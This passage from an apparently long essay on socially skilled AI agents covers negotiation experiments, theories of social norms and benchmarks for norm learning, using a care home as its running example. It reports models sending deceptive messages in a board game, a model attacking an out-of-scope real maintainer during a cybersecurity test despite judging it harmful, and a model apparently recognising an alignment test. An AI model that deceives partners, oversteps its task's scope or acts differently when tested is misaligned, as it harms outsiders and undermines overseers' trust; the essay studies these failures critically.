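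In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models in a board game similar to Risk. Four players, each with a secret objective, compete for territory. They can negotiate in private but don't have to keep their agreements. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and AI players then replayed the games from the same starting positions.

| | Humans | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
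|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The people bargained harder and promised less help than the models did. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the human players did, but it sent deceptive messages in almost a third of its negotiations. A record of kept promises is therefore not good evidence of honesty. O'Neill and colleagues inferred deception from the agents' written reasoning, which they did not have for the human players.

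Agents can fail by sharing too much as well as too little. In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests agents that move around simulated rooms, cooperative tasks usually failed because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it. In mixed-motive tasks, agents had to decide whether to share a fact at all, and some revealed their private objectives so early that partners could block them. The care agent faces both problems when it must tell the pharmacy that a prescription is urgent without revealing the diagnosis.

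Ranking models by comparing scores across these studies would be unwise. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a well-known negotiation test, which found that results could depend on the choice of model and the software around it.

### Whether social skill makes manipulation easier

An agent that can tell what someone wants can also tell how to mislead or obstruct her. The scheduling experiments directly support this objection, because the same program raised its weak partner's results when it gained a point for the partner's success and lowered them when it lost a point. In the board game, telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%.

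However, deception may have helped little more than honest bargaining would have. O'Neill and colleagues also told agents to propose deals that favoured themselves, or to seek more support from opponents. Each instruction raised the win rate to 30.9%, although neither forbade deception. The game also ends when somebody wins, so a betrayal on the last turn has no later consequences in the game, whereas a care agent has to keep dealing with the same pharmacy.

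A more skilled agent can leave people worse off without deceiving anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's employees in an office marketplace. Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100, and Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted and how their agent should negotiate, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger Opus model earned sellers $2.68 more per item than the weaker Haiku model and saved buyers $2.45. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of about $22, yet people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. A resident whose agent negotiates with a better one might overpay for years without complaining.

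Keeping agents socially inept would not solve this, because other people's agents will be socially adept. Small models are also starting to acquire the skill. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), models with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as much larger GPT models after being trained through strategic interaction. An inept agent would also miss that a resident who says she is "fine" is in pain.

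It makes more sense to limit what agents do with the skill. A care agent can usefully predict that a resident will want company at four even if it is poor at persuasion. When it does try to influence her, staff could ask whether the attempt would still work if she knew what it was doing. Saying "You've eaten alone all week, so I thought you might like the lounge" passes this test, but posing as her grandson fails. The test is too lenient on flattery, which can work even on people who recognise it, and it does not settle whether the agent should be changing her preferences at all.

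Developers should also measure how an agent's partners fare. Dann and colleagues reported both agents' completed goals, so their results show the difference between helping and obstructing. If a test reported only the agent's own score, an agent that succeeded by cheating its partners, like the telephone swindler, would score well.

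## Social norms and how they enter an agent's decisions

A socially skilled agent may correctly infer that a resident is asleep behind her closed door, but it also needs to know whether it may go in. If everyone in the care home knocks and waits for an answer before entering a resident's room, an agent that lives there for years should do the same, even when it is in a hurry or nobody is watching.

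### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, because people don't demand it of one another.

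| | What it is | Care-home example | If someone departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A routine that one person follows without thinking | A nurse always starts her round at room 1 | She has to think about what to do next |
| Convention | A pattern that everyone prefers to follow as long as the others do | Trolleys keep to the right | Trolleys collide |
| Social norm | A standard that people demand of one another | Knock before entering | Others disapprove |
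| Law | A formal standard with stated penalties | Keep medical records confidential | An authority can impose the penalty |
| Value | A broad standard that applies in many situations | Privacy | It depends on which norms the act also breaks |
| Goal | An outcome that an agent tries to bring about | Breakfast served by nine | The agent tries again or gives up |

A habit can become a convention and then a norm. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, describe pedestrians who at first keep right out of habit. Once nearly everyone does so, keeping right also prevents collisions, which makes it a convention. It has become a norm when people think it is the proper way to walk and keep right even when alone in the street at midnight.

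Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition, because a community might keep a norm for years without having to punish anyone. They also treat norms as varying in how strongly they demand compliance, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". When they asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A care agent that has learned to knock at bedroom doors therefore knows little about how to behave in the dining room.

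### Two explanations of the same rule

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms through conditional preferences. On her account, a nurse prefers to knock before entering a room as long as she believes that enough of her colleagues knock and that enough of them think she ought to. A norm can therefore collapse because people misjudge what others do. Suppose the nurses all favour knocking and do it on 80% of visits overall, but on only 40% during the breakfast rush, which is when they see one another. Each concludes that most of the others have stopped. If she knocks only when she believes that most of her colleagues do, she stops too. Telling the staff the overall figure might be enough to save the norm.

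In 2012, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a theory of how self-interested agents could come to punish the same behaviour, even though punishing leaves the punisher worse off. By punishment they mean any harm, including mockery and exclusion, that bystanders impose on someone for behaviour the group disapproves of. They treat retaliation by a victim acting purely on her own sense of right and wrong separately. Bystanders can coordinate only if the group has a shared way of classifying behaviour as punishable or not, which may be unspoken custom or the rulings of a recognised body.

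Suppose half the staff would scold a nurse for walking through a half-open door, and the other half would see the door as an invitation. She can't predict how people will react, and anyone who scolds her may get no support. If the residents' council rules that a half-open door counts as closed, everyone can object to the same thing. Hadfield and Weingast argue that rulings can do this only if they are, among other things, clear, stable and neutral. A trusted body can then change a rule without disrupting the whole order.

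The two accounts differ on whether a nurse would knock when visiting a resident with advanced dementia at three in the morning, with nobody else in the corridor. On Bicchieri's account, she knocks because her beliefs about her colleagues are the same as at noon. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a purely self-interested nurse has no reason to knock unless someone might find out.

The theory assumes self-interest, which makes it useful for AI agents, since they may have no human wish to fit in. It implies that an agent needs normative competence, which is the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. But an agent that responded only to sanctions would give the least protection to residents who cannot complain. At night, the care agent should behave more like Bicchieri's nurse.

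### Norms as limits fixed in advance

In 1995, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed giving artificial agents "social laws", which designers work out before the agents start running. A social law rules out some of an agent's actions. It must rule out enough to keep the agents out of one another's way, but still leave each agent a way to reach its goals. For example, robots that must keep right in corridors won't meet head-on, but a law against entering any corridor that another robot is using might leave a robot stuck for hours.

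Designers can also make a violation physically impossible, which Mellema and colleagues call regimenting a norm. Their example is a school that puts up a barrier where parents must not park. A care home could fit doors that open for the robot only after it has knocked and someone has answered. The norm would then hold even if the robot's goals had drifted or it had misjudged the situation.

When a limit like this conflicts with a goal, the goal always loses. If the robot waits 30 seconds at each of 20 doors, breakfast finishes ten minutes later. That may be acceptable, but a conflict between two limits is worse. Suppose the robot must also check every hour on a resident who has had a fall. At two in the morning she is asleep and doesn't answer, so the robot breaks one rule if it enters and the other if it stays outside. A designer could add an exception for falls, but would have to think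 of it beforehand, and twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a million ways.

Fixed limits also become outdated. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno point out in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* that an agent able to adopt new norms can move between societies without being redesigned internally. A robot with built-in rules needs an engineer to update it whenever the household changes one. Fixed limits make most sense for a few rules that are easy to state and should rarely change, such as which medicine cupboards the robot may open.

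### Norms as costs

An agent can instead treat a norm as a price. It complies when

g < p × s

where g is what it would gain by breaking the norm, p is the chance that someone detects this, and s is the size of the sanction. Suppose the robot gains 3 by walking straight in, because it finishes sooner, and loses 10 if someone catches it. During the day the chance of detection is 0.4, so the expected sanction is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the robot knocks. At night the chance is 0.2, the expected sanction is only 2, and the robot walks in.

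Getting caught occasionally won't change this. Over ten nights, with one visit a night, the robot has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, but on average it still gains 30 and loses only 20. The home could make the robot knock at night by raising the chance of detection above 0.3 or the sanction above 15. A long-lived agent may face a larger sanction than a short-lived one, because losing people's trust affects everything it does later. But it also has years to learn which corridors are unmonitored.

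Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos build a formal model on this view in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*. In their model, a norm expresses a preference of whoever benefits from it, and the agent it binds may comply only to avoid a sanction. They describe a student who wants to keep a library book past its due date, but wants even more to avoid a fine. If nobody has a duty to issue fines, the model has two stable outcomes, and in one of them the student keeps the book. When the library obliges a finance agent to fine late borrowers, the only stable outcome is that the student returns the book on time. The norm for borrowers works because another norm binds whoever issues the fines, which was also Hadfield and Weingast's concern.

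The robot can decide what to do about the resident who has had a fall by comparing the penalties for breaking each norm. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm that minimises the total penalty for violations, which is higher for stronger norms and longer violations. Suppose the penalty is 6 for entering without an answer and 4 an hour for leaving her unchecked. The robot should go in if nobody else can check on her for two hours, because 8 is more than 6, but should wait if a nurse will come within the hour. This is sensible, but it depends on numbers that someone has to supply.

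### Norms as reasons among other reasons

In 2001, Jan Broersen and colleagues proposed BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires), which adds obligations as a separate component to the belief-desire-intention design. The four components can recommend different actions, and a fixed order of priority determines which recommendation the agent follows. A "social" agent puts its obligations before its desires, so it knocks on a resident's door and waits for an answer even though it wants to finish early. A "selfish" agent reverses the order. The agent also needs a ranking among its obligations in case two of them conflict. If checking on a resident who has fallen ranks above waiting for an answer, the agent goes in.

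A fixed order is easy to predict but does not reflect how much is at stake. In the model by López y López and colleagues, the agent weighs each case. A norm specifies whom it binds, who benefits, when it applies, what the exceptions are, and what rewards or punishments follow. The agent compares the importance of the goals it would have to give up to comply, the goals a reward would help, and the goals a punishment would damage. It then either intends to follow the norm or rejects it.

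Suppose the robot has a goal of finishing breakfast by nine, with an importance of 5, and waiting at doors would make it miss that goal. If it walks in without waiting, staff will bar it from the east wing, and it will fail at its goal of delivering drinks there, which has an importance of 8. It therefore follows the norm of waiting and gives up on finishing by nine. If the punishment threatened only a goal with an importance of 3, the robot would reject the norm, walk in, and give up that goal instead.

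López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that punishment always follows a violation. Otherwise, the robot would walk in whenever the chance of punishment was below 5/8, and the problem of the empty corridor would return. Their model also allows for reasons that do not depend on sanctions. An agent may follow a social code that carries no punishment, or stay in a group to repay a member who voluntarily helped it. A designer could give the robot the goal of respecting residents' privacy, with an importance of 7, which outweighs the breakfast target at any hour, whether or not anyone is watching.

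An agent in this model also decides whether to join a group by comparing the goals that membership would help with those that its duties would hinder. It may have to stay after getting what it wanted, like a borrower who still has a loan to repay. Belonging to several groups creates further conflicts. If the care agent also joins a hospital's network, the home may expect it to tell a family about a fall immediately, while the network expects it to say nothing until a doctor has seen the patient.

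When norms conflict, every agent has to break one of them, so it is better to design in advance how it chooses, even though an agent that can reject norms may seem alarming. The importance values are the weak point. López y López and colleagues assume a function that supplies them. In a language-model agent they would come from training and instructions, with no guarantee that privacy would get the intended 7.

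### Sarma's argument that optimisers cannot be governed by norms

In all the schemes that weigh norms, a large enough gain can outweigh the norm. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that this disqualifies a whole class of AI systems, whatever numbers their designers choose. Her main target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on an estimate of what people prefer. The argument runs as follows:

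- To be governed by norms, a system must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, however much it would gain. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
- The system must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary. The alarm that stops it must not depend on the reasoning it interrupts, since that reasoning may be what has gone wrong. She calls this apophatic responsiveness.
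- An optimising system puts everything it values on a single scale, so anything can be traded for enough of something else.
- It always goes for the highest-scoring output, so nothing in it can simply stop. A refusal is just another output that happened to score well.
- Norms therefore cannot govern such a system, and making it larger or training it better will not help.

Many norms would fail Sarma's requirement that a boundary never yield. A nurse who smells smoke should open the door without knocking, yet norms still govern her. Malle and colleagues describe norms as varying in strength, with people settling conflicts between them by following the stronger one. Sarma could reply that she requires only some boundaries to be absolute, such as never deceiving a patient about a treatment. Her conclusion should then be limited to absolute prohibitions, which are only a small part of what a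 care agent has to learn.

Her account of the alarm conflicts with what she writes about norms. She says norms differ from rules because they apply even in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But she argues that the alarm cannot work by inference, since a monitor that reasons would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. She compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a stove. Suppose the care agent is about to read a resident's letter aloud in the lounge. To notice that this would violate the resident's privacy, the agent has to understand the letter and who is listening, and it is hard to see how a reflex could do that.

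The claim about a single scale is stronger. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 and user satisfaction normally adds 10, so the system will sacrifice accuracy once doing so brings 101 in satisfaction. But if satisfaction can never add more than 10, the system never makes the trade, even though both values are on one scale. Sarma could answer that a boundary which holds only because no gain is large enough to outweigh it is not a real boundary, though it works just as well for the user. However, nobody can be sure that the scores a language model has learned have such a ceiling. Sarma cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, as evidence that refusals do give way.

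Designers can also remove forbidden actions before the system compares the rest, as Yang and colleagues did for agents with several users. The system then cannot choose a forbidden action, however high it would have scored. Sarma classes such filters as external management of an instrument, which she takes to show that the optimiser inside cannot govern itself. She may be right about the optimiser, but the resident has to deal with the whole system, including the filter. Elsewhere Sarma accepts that it is an open design question whether an added component could supply the missing control.

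Much of the disagreement is about whether a trained model is still an optimiser. Sarma answers the objection that evolution also optimised human beings by saying that it produced mechanisms which now run by their own logic and do not calculate fitness at each moment. But training also produces a mechanism, and a trained language model usually runs with fixed weights and does not look up a reward before each word. Sarma insists that maximising an objective determines every step the model takes, but a critic can reply that this describes how the model came about, as it does for people. Her argument works only if the two cases differ in a relevant way, which she mostly asserts without showing.

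Sarma's practical advice does not depend on her proof. She wants people to remain accountable for what an AI system does and to have enough time to check its work. A nurse who has to approve a hundred of the care agent's notes in an hour will only have time to check that the fields are filled in.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

An agent may know a norm without following it. Malle and colleagues define having a norm as knowing that people follow and demand it, and complying as acting on that knowledge. Recent evidence shows how large the gap between knowing and complying can be.

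In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out a cybersecurity exercise. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic uses for public models.

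Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, adding up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue from each version or asked it about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

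The models may have failed partly because they often did not consider real harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any reasoning about it. When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often concluded from weak evidence that the person was simulated. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

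These results fit Sarma's prediction that a model's stated reasons will not constrain what it does. But models trained in broadly similar ways behaved differently, so the results do not show that optimisation itself is the cause. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these tests, though Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it recognised them as tests of its alignment. People also break norms they sincerely endorse, especially when absorbed in a task.

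A care home therefore shouldn't rely on quizzing an agent about its norms, because an agent that gives all the right answers may still walk into bedrooms when it is behind schedule. Before each serious action, the agent's harness could ask it directly whether the action would cause harm, and block the action if it answers yes. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this safeguard, and it would be incomplete, since every model they examined sometimes gave bad reasons even when asked directly whether the maintainer was real.

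### Revising norms

A norm that suited everyone when the agent arrived may later stop serving its purpose. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes revising norms by comparing them with the values of the people they govern. A community is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and values are aligned, so that people can follow the norms without acting against what they care about. The equilibrium never lasts, because people come and go and circumstances change. Ajmeri and colleagues think that being close to it is enough, and that some disobedience can be healthy.

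Counting violations is a poor way to find out whether a norm needs revising. Suppose staff knock on 95% of visits, but 14 of the 20 residents have become too deaf to hear it. Compliance is high, but the norm protects the privacy of only six people. Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures of how far a norm promotes people's values, and of whether people follow it because they believe in it or fear a sanction. The home could keep the norm's purpose by having staff and robots flash a light outside the rooms of residents who can't hear a knock.

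A single violation may mean nothing, but repeated violations or complaints suggest that something is wrong with the norm. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that agents could test a norm by departing from it when the risk is low and explaining why. For example, the care agent might flash a light at one deaf resident's door before anyone has changed the rule. It would be safer for the agent to propose this and wait for permission, since an agent that misjudges harm could also misjudge which departures are low-risk.

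How often the home changes its rules also matters. If it changes them every week, staff and agents can't learn what to expect of one another, but if it changes them once in five years, people will start to ignore them. Compliance may also collapse once enough people have lost faith in a norm, and nobody yet knows how to predict that tipping point. Ajmeri and colleagues describe six open problems of this kind but do not offer a working system.

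When a norm changes, the agent has to stop following the old one. Mellema and colleagues point out that people's habits gradually lose their connection to the goals they once served, after which information alone fails to change the habits. An agent that imitates its own past actions could have the same problem. If its notes record who issued each norm, when, and for what purpose, it can at least tell which version is current.

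Norms and values can also become aligned because the values change. Ajmeri and colleagues propose "value reflection", in which people or their agents reconsider their values when they repeatedly find that they can't satisfy both those values and the norms. They want the process to be open and to respect people's autonomy. But a measure of alignment would improve just as much if residents stopped caring about privacy. If a growing number of residents no longer mind the robot walking in, the home should find out whether they have come to like its visits or have given up expecting to be asked.

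## Learning a community's unwritten norms

Every care home has unwritten norms. In one home, nobody sits in the armchair by the window because it belonged to a resident who died last year. In another, people cross the lounge behind the armchairs, although walking through the middle is shorter. A new nurse learns these norms by watching her colleagues and noticing when they frown at her. An agent with normative competence could learn them the same way.

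### Why training can't supply every norm

Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers can't load all of a community's norms into an agent in advance. Instructions always leave gaps. People fill them with norms and laws, but those also have gaps, and they change. An agent also has to predict whether the people around it will object to something. It therefore has to judge, when it acts, what the community accepts.

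Good judgement cannot replace local knowledge, because judgement needs evidence, and no agent could deduce that one particular armchair is off limits. Judgement does have an advantage over clear rules, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes as predictable but liable to fail in unforeseen situations, whereas judgement can adapt to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that an approach favouring judgement should, in principle, cope better when circumstances change. Staff could also tell the agent their norms, which works well when someone can state them, but people often notice a norm of their own only when a newcomer breaks it.

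### Why groups keep arbitrary rules

The armchair rule is a "silly rule", which *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines as a rule that brings nobody else a direct material benefit when someone follows it. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, does bring others such a benefit. Groups can still care deeply about silly rules and punish people who break them.

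The paper's main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that worked out which steps make an arrow fly would probably leave out the smoke and the dark feathers. This would break Awá norms, because the villagers mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers.

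Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why silly rules might help a group. In their model, a member benefits from staying in a group only if more than half the members would punish someone who wronged another member, but nobody knows how many would. Serious wrongs are rare, and a member who is wronged and then finds that nobody will help has already been harmed. Silly rules give members more chances to see who objects when a rule is broken, with little at stake.

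Suppose a nurse vaguely expects that 60% of her colleagues would support her if a visitor shouted at her. The model might represent this as 1.2 imaginary colleagues who would and 0.8 who wouldn't, since 1.2/2 = 0.6. If a visitor shouts and a colleague does nothing, her estimate falls to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and she may decide to leave. But if she had first seen ten visitors sit in the armchair, and colleagues object six times, her estimate before anyone shouted would be 7.2/12, which is still 0.6 but rests on far more evidence. One failure to help would then lower it only to 7.2/13, or 0.55.

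Simulations of groups of 100 agents supported this. When members lost confidence even though 60% were still willing to punish, about three quarters of the groups survived if nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because the groups no longer protected them.

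The benefit depends on silly rules placing little burden on the group. When members were already confident about how many others would punish violations, extra silly rules only made groups shrink and collapse more often as the burden of enforcement grew. A care home with a settled staff might therefore do better with fewer silly rules, such as those about armchairs.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) identifies practice as another possible benefit. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point per berry. Agents could punish one another with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Eating it marked an agent with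 a colour the others could see, and an agent that punished a marked one gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too late for them to connect it with what they had eaten. They did learn when eating it was taboo, and they learned sooner when a second taboo covered a harmless berry. The extra offences gave them more practice at punishing, and catching an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate.

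This support for silly rules is limited because the researchers built in both the marks and the reward for punishing, and the second taboo raised groups' earnings significantly only in the middle of training. Silly rules may instead persist because they are an easy way to show membership, or because people can't tell which inherited practices matter. Köster and colleagues mention cultures that prevent long-term harm to health by soaking maize in an alkaline solution, often without knowing why it helps. An agent should therefore be slow to drop a rule just because it sees no point in it.

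An agent should still try to learn which rules are important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect an agent that treats all rules alike to make two mistakes. After moving to another home, it would assume that the armchair rule is as likely to apply there as the rule about locking the medicine cupboard, although important rules vary less from place to place. In an emergency, when it couldn't follow every rule, it would neglect both equally instead of giving up the armchair rule first.

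### Inferring a norm from what people do

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, treat norm learning as a problem of probability, much as inverse planning does for goals. Their agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible norms. A prohibition combines an action with a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.
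2. It gives each norm a starting probability, called a prior.
3. It works out how others would probably act if they followed the norm while pursuing their own interests, and how they would act without it.
4. It watches them, and raises the probability of norms that predicted their actions well.
5. It follows a norm once its probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95.

The agent assumes that everyone knows and follows the same norms. This lets it combine evidence from different people without working out what each of them believes.

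Suppose a care agent sees five people cross the lounge, and each takes the detour behind the armchairs. It starts with a probability of 0.1 that a norm requires this. If there is a norm, each person takes the detour with probability 0.9, and if there isn't, with probability 0.2. The probability of a norm is then

0.1 × 0.9⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.995

It was 0.33 after the first person, 0.69 after the second, 0.91 after the third and 0.98 after the fourth. If a sixth person walks straight across the middle, it falls only to 0.96, so one violation has little effect.

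The calculation goes wrong if something else explains all five detours. Suppose a wet floor was as likely beforehand as a norm and would make people take the detour just as often. The probability of a norm then stays near one half, however many people take the detour. A sanction could help show whether there is a norm, because people may warn someone who steps on a wet floor but are unlikely to treat her as rude.

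Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agent in a simulated world of orchards and a river, where three experienced agents followed five of 68 possible norms. The learner acquired most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions. It did worst on a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

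It also learned norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. For example, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the others never let pollution get that high. More watching made the problem worse. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms it believed in had been real. An agent that lives in a care home for years could collect many imaginary rules.

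### A test with 50 hidden norms

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents could learn norms they had not encountered before. A newcomer joins a small community in a simulated place such as a café and has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm. When an agent breaks it, a red cross appears on the agent for one step, but nothing physically stops the agent or keeps it from finishing its errands.

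The 50 norms are arbitrary so that models can't recall them from training. Access norms restrict where agents may go, and procedure norms restrict how or when they may move. Coordination norms prescribe how agents queue, such as in a zigzag. Allocation norms determine who gets what, such as which seats are for agents with a certain shirt colour.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it sees everyone's positions, actions and red crosses, chooses a move, and updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze that statement and give the agent new errands in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. It succeeds only if it finishes both errands without violating the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring it. The table shows success rates in the familiar layout.

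| | All norms | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| Best human results, on 25 of the norms | 88% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% |

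The errands themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once the researchers told it what they were, so its main difficulty was learning them. What the models learned carried over fairly well to unfamiliar layouts, where Opus's success rate fell only to 51.3%. Four small open models succeeded at most 4% of the time.

The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people tried two norms each, so each norm got about four attempts, and Li and colleagues counted only the best one.

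The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and seeing sanctions. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but changed its mind only after it was sanctioned itself.

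A Bayesian learner would have dropped that belief far sooner. Even if only one violation in ten was punished, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, either mainly or along with learning from their own mistakes.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves were permitted worked best, raising success from 0 to 13.7%. The trained models still hardly revised their beliefs after watching others. Larger models might gain more, but nobody has yet tested that on these norms.

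Learning norms by trial and error would be a problem in a care home, where each mistake affects somebody. An agent shouldn't have to read a resident's letter aloud to learn that letters are private. Staff should state the important norms from the start and let the agent discover those that are harmless to break, such as where people sit, on its own.

### Copying habits along with norms

Watching others can also teach an agent too much. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The group has a hidden norm about how to write, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer's answer breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." and don't share their reasoning, so the newcomer does worse on the questions.

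Newcomers that kept only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the 48 norms tested. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that infers the norm and rewrites the newcomer's answer to fit it. Of the four designs they compared, one imitates the style of the group's messages, one writes down a rule before editing the answer, one estimates what each member believes and expects, and one compares the group's messages with answers the group refused. All four helped, but how much depended on the model and the kind of norm.

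The researchers next gave the other agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. Modules that followed the norm better tended to copy more of these quirks. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the module's written rule required that symbol, a second symbol and two odd words. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less.

Newcomers tended to copy other agents' pointless habits even when this used up words they needed. Answers were limited to 200 words, and some agents had wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Copying these left newcomers less room for the answer and the norm. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a downside.

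Language models don't always confuse habits with norms. In another NormGym test, all the other agents also showed an irrelevant behaviour that was never sanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this behaviour for the norm, and still scored perfectly on six of eight norms. However, it had already mastered these norms, and the red crosses showed it exactly which moves were wrong. In the discussions, refusals came without a reason, and the newcomer had only two members to learn from. Clearer feedback may explain much of the difference between the two results.

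*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier design that instead helps an agent work out whose rulings a group actually follows. In a fruit-picking game, agents with this module were quicker to identify the institution that the others obeyed and better at ignoring one that nobody obeyed. A care agent might use it to learn that staff follow the residents' council and ignore a former manager's poster.

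It is unclear whether an agent needs a special component for norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* presents evidence that people learn norms largely through general processes of reward and punishment. In some experiments, brain areas that process punishment became active when people heard that others disagreed with their rating of a face or a piece of music. The NormGym agents had no special component for norms and were only instructed to keep a written belief about the norm and a record of violations. Much of the benefit may come simply from directing a model's attention to norms.

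### Missing norms the model already knows

Attention is also the main problem with familiar norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes. The model could complete each errand by either following or breaking a common norm, such as using a crosswalk. The instructions did not mention the norm, but the picture showed what made it relevant.

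| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A general category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

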